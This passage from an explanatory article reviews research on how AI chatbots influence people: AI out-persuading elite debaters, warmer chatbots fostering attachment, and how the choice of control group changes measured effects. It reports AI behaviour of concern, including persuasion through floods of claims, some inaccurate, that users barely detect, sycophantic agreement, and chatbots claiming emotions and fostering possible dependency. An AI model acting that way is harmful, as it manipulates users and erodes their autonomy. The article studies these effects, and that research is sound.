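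*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text with either a person or a leading AI model, without being told which. The control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Many returned for a second experiment after coaching. During the coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

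| Human persuaders | Effect compared with the neutral chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In each of the first four rows, the two numbers add up to about 13, which is AI's effect compared with the neutral chat. So the same conversations have an effect of about 13 points compared with a chat about something else, but less than 5 compared with an elite debater. The lead in the last row comes from the coaching experiment alone, where AI did slightly better.

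AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to messages of roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limits also cut the factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the average number of claims closely predicted how much people changed their minds. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could barely tell when their partner's claims were false.

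The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a company that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe AI as more than three times as effective.

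The choice of control changes that ratio but not the difference of 14.7 pence. If the neutral chat had put people in a generous mood and raised the average donation by 3 pence, the effects compared with no chat would be 24.3 and 9.6 pence, and AI would be only two and a half times as effective. If the chat had instead bored people and lowered the average donation by 3 pence, the effects would be 18.3 and 3.6 pence, and AI would be five times as effective.

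The effects also shrank over time. The researchers questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the fourth experiment received a new bonus, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

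### A month with a warmer or colder chatbot

In another of the Institute's studies, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot was one of five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. The researchers had adjusted the model's internal activity so that the versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions, which they call *relationship-seeking*, joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have experiences of their own.

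In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth session, the gap was only 4 points. But over the same month, people with a warm version felt an average of 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. They were also more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool, and somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious.

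Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm chatbot, and the warmest version put some people off. A trial that compared only the two extremes would have underestimated how attached people can become. Similarly, in the search-engine experiment described earlier, the effect of any one change to the page was a lower bound on what the platform could do.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a possible sign of dependency. It was more common with the warm versions, with about one additional case for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

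Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. This result comes from comparing one chatbot with another, so it doesn't show whether a month of talking to *any* chatbot does people good. To examine that, the researchers also studied 1,506 people who had a single conversation and came back a month later.

In the month-long trial, half of the people discussed personal matters with the chatbot and the other half discussed politics. The first group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the second. However, they were no worse off than people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the political group had improved. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that the personal conversations were more a missed opportunity than a direct harm. The evidence for this is weaker than for their other findings, because people weren't randomly assigned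 to the studies.

### How the control changes the finding

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin of the London School of Economics argues that the choice of control can change the sign of an effect as well as its size. Tappin also worked on the study of expert persuaders.

The two-plan example shows how this can happen. With the balanced comparison, 90% of customers get the plan that suits them. Suppose that with a human broker, 95% would.

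| What the control group gets | Share who get the right plan | Effect of the balanced comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | 70% | +20 points |
| Neutral text about travel | 70% | +20 points |
| Another AI model, which pitches A | 50% | +40 points |
| Another AI model, which gives an equally good comparison | 90% | 0 |
| A human broker | 95% | −5 points |
| What customers usually do, if half see a broker and half see nobody | 82.5% | +7.5 points |

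Every row describes the same assistant. The first two rows match only because the text about travel happens not to affect the choice. In a real trial, comparing them would show whether merely taking part had changed people.

Tappin's main example is a study in *Science* about sycophantic chatbots, which tend to flatter people and agree with them. People who discussed a quarrel with a sycophantic chatbot became surer that they were in the right, and less willing to apologise, than people who discussed it with a non-sycophantic one. In one experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's behaviour as unacceptable. Most people would probably discuss a quarrel with a friend or their spouse, who might take their side even more readily than the sycophantic chatbot did.

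Tappin describes an experiment that compared a chatbot's effect on loneliness with the effects of several alternatives. People who talked to GPT-3 for 15 minutes felt less lonely afterwards, as did people who talked to an anonymous stranger online, but people who watched YouTube or sat alone with their thoughts did not. The chatbot therefore looks helpful compared with YouTube but no better than a stranger. The study didn't include time with friends or family, and Tappin thinks the chatbot might have looked harmful by that comparison.

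A control that sounds like no treatment can also have an effect of its own. In a trial of Therabot, a chatbot built for mental health treatment, symptoms improved more over four weeks among people using it than among people on a waiting list. But being on a waiting list may make people feel worse, because they know that help exists and they aren't getting it, and this could account for part of Therabot's apparent benefit. The waiting list is a fair comparison for someone who would have to wait months for a therapist, but not for someone who could see one now.

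The same pattern appears in studies of what people know. People who used ChatGPT ended up better informed about crime rates and vaccine safety than people who looked nothing up, and about as well informed as people who searched the web. In another study, ChatGPT's fact-checks were less helpful than those of human researchers. Tappin points out that most of these studies used older models, so newer ones might do better.

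Tappin also finds the problem in the EU's AI Act, which bans certain manipulative techniques if they cause someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and significant harm results or is likely. As far as he can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines explain what "otherwise" means. It could mean a world without the AI system, with a different version of it, or with other sources of information, and the same system might break the law on one reading but not another.

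Tappin argues that no baseline is correct for every purpose, but that studies of how chatbots affect society should compare them with whatever people would otherwise be doing. Evidence about what chatbots are replacing is hard to collect, because computer records omit what people do offline and people don't always remember or report their habits accurately. Widespread chatbot use can also change the alternatives. For example, a friend someone would have called may be less available because she is using a chatbot too.

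A neutral chat is a better control than people's usual alternative for measuring how far an AI system can steer them. The usual alternative might be an equally persuasive human, who would hide the system's effect just as the rival's pitch hid the assistant's. The usual alternative is the better control for measuring what difference the system makes to people's lives.

### Rating real conversations

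All these trials put people in situations that researchers designed. An observational study from January 2026 instead rated 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower the user. It had no control group and didn't try to estimate what users would have thought or done without Claude.

This approach can cover far more people and subjects than a trial, including cases that no ethics committee would let researchers create. It can also find patterns too rare to show up in a few thousand assigned conversations. But suppose two people ask Claude to write a message to their partner and send it unchanged. Without Claude, one would have written much the same message and the other would have apologised. The two conversations could look identical and get the same rating, although Claude changed only the second person's decision.

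A high "potential" rating identifies a conversation in which the user *could* have lost some control over her beliefs or choices. The results from Shen and colleagues are a reason not to treat such ratings as a measure of how far anyone moved. Researchers could use the ratings to find worrying kinds of conversation, then test safe versions of them against a control in trials.

### Longer use, chosen use and objectionable change

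Most trials consist of one short conversation, but some people talk to a chatbot every day for years. We can't work out the effect of years of use by adding up the effects of single conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an effect had faded within months, but they don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain it or make it grow. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, beliefs about AI consciousness changed after a month of regular contact with a warm chatbot, but showed no detectable change after a single conversation.

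Trials also assign people to conversations they might never have chosen. Suppose a trial that assigns every customer to hear the assistant's pitch for plan A finds an effect of 40 points. If the conversation were optional, only one customer in ten would have it, and 80% of those customers already like plan A enough to pick it without the pitch. The pitch raises that share to 90%, which is an effect of 10 points among those customers and 1 point across all customers.

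The error can also go the other way, because people who seek out a chatbot when they are lonely or in crisis may be much easier to influence than the average volunteer. Kirk and colleagues warn that their results for the general population may not apply to such people. One remedy is to randomise access to a system and let people decide how much to use it. Tappin mentions similar experiments on social media, in which researchers asked people to deactivate their accounts for a while.

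Tappin thinks far fewer people would spend five or ten minutes discussing politics with a chatbot than would watch a 30-second advert. A campaign could therefore change more votes with adverts, even though they are less persuasive to each person who sees them.

Researchers also can't set out to cause serious harm, so they use small bonuses and invented products. These trials can't show whether someone who would risk a £1 bonus on a chatbot's advice would be just as trusting with her savings or much more careful.

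As in the conspiracy experiments described at the start, the size of an effect doesn't show whether the influence was objectionable. People may have changed their minds because of good arguments, manipulation or both, so Akbulut and colleagues call their measure *persuasive* efficacy.
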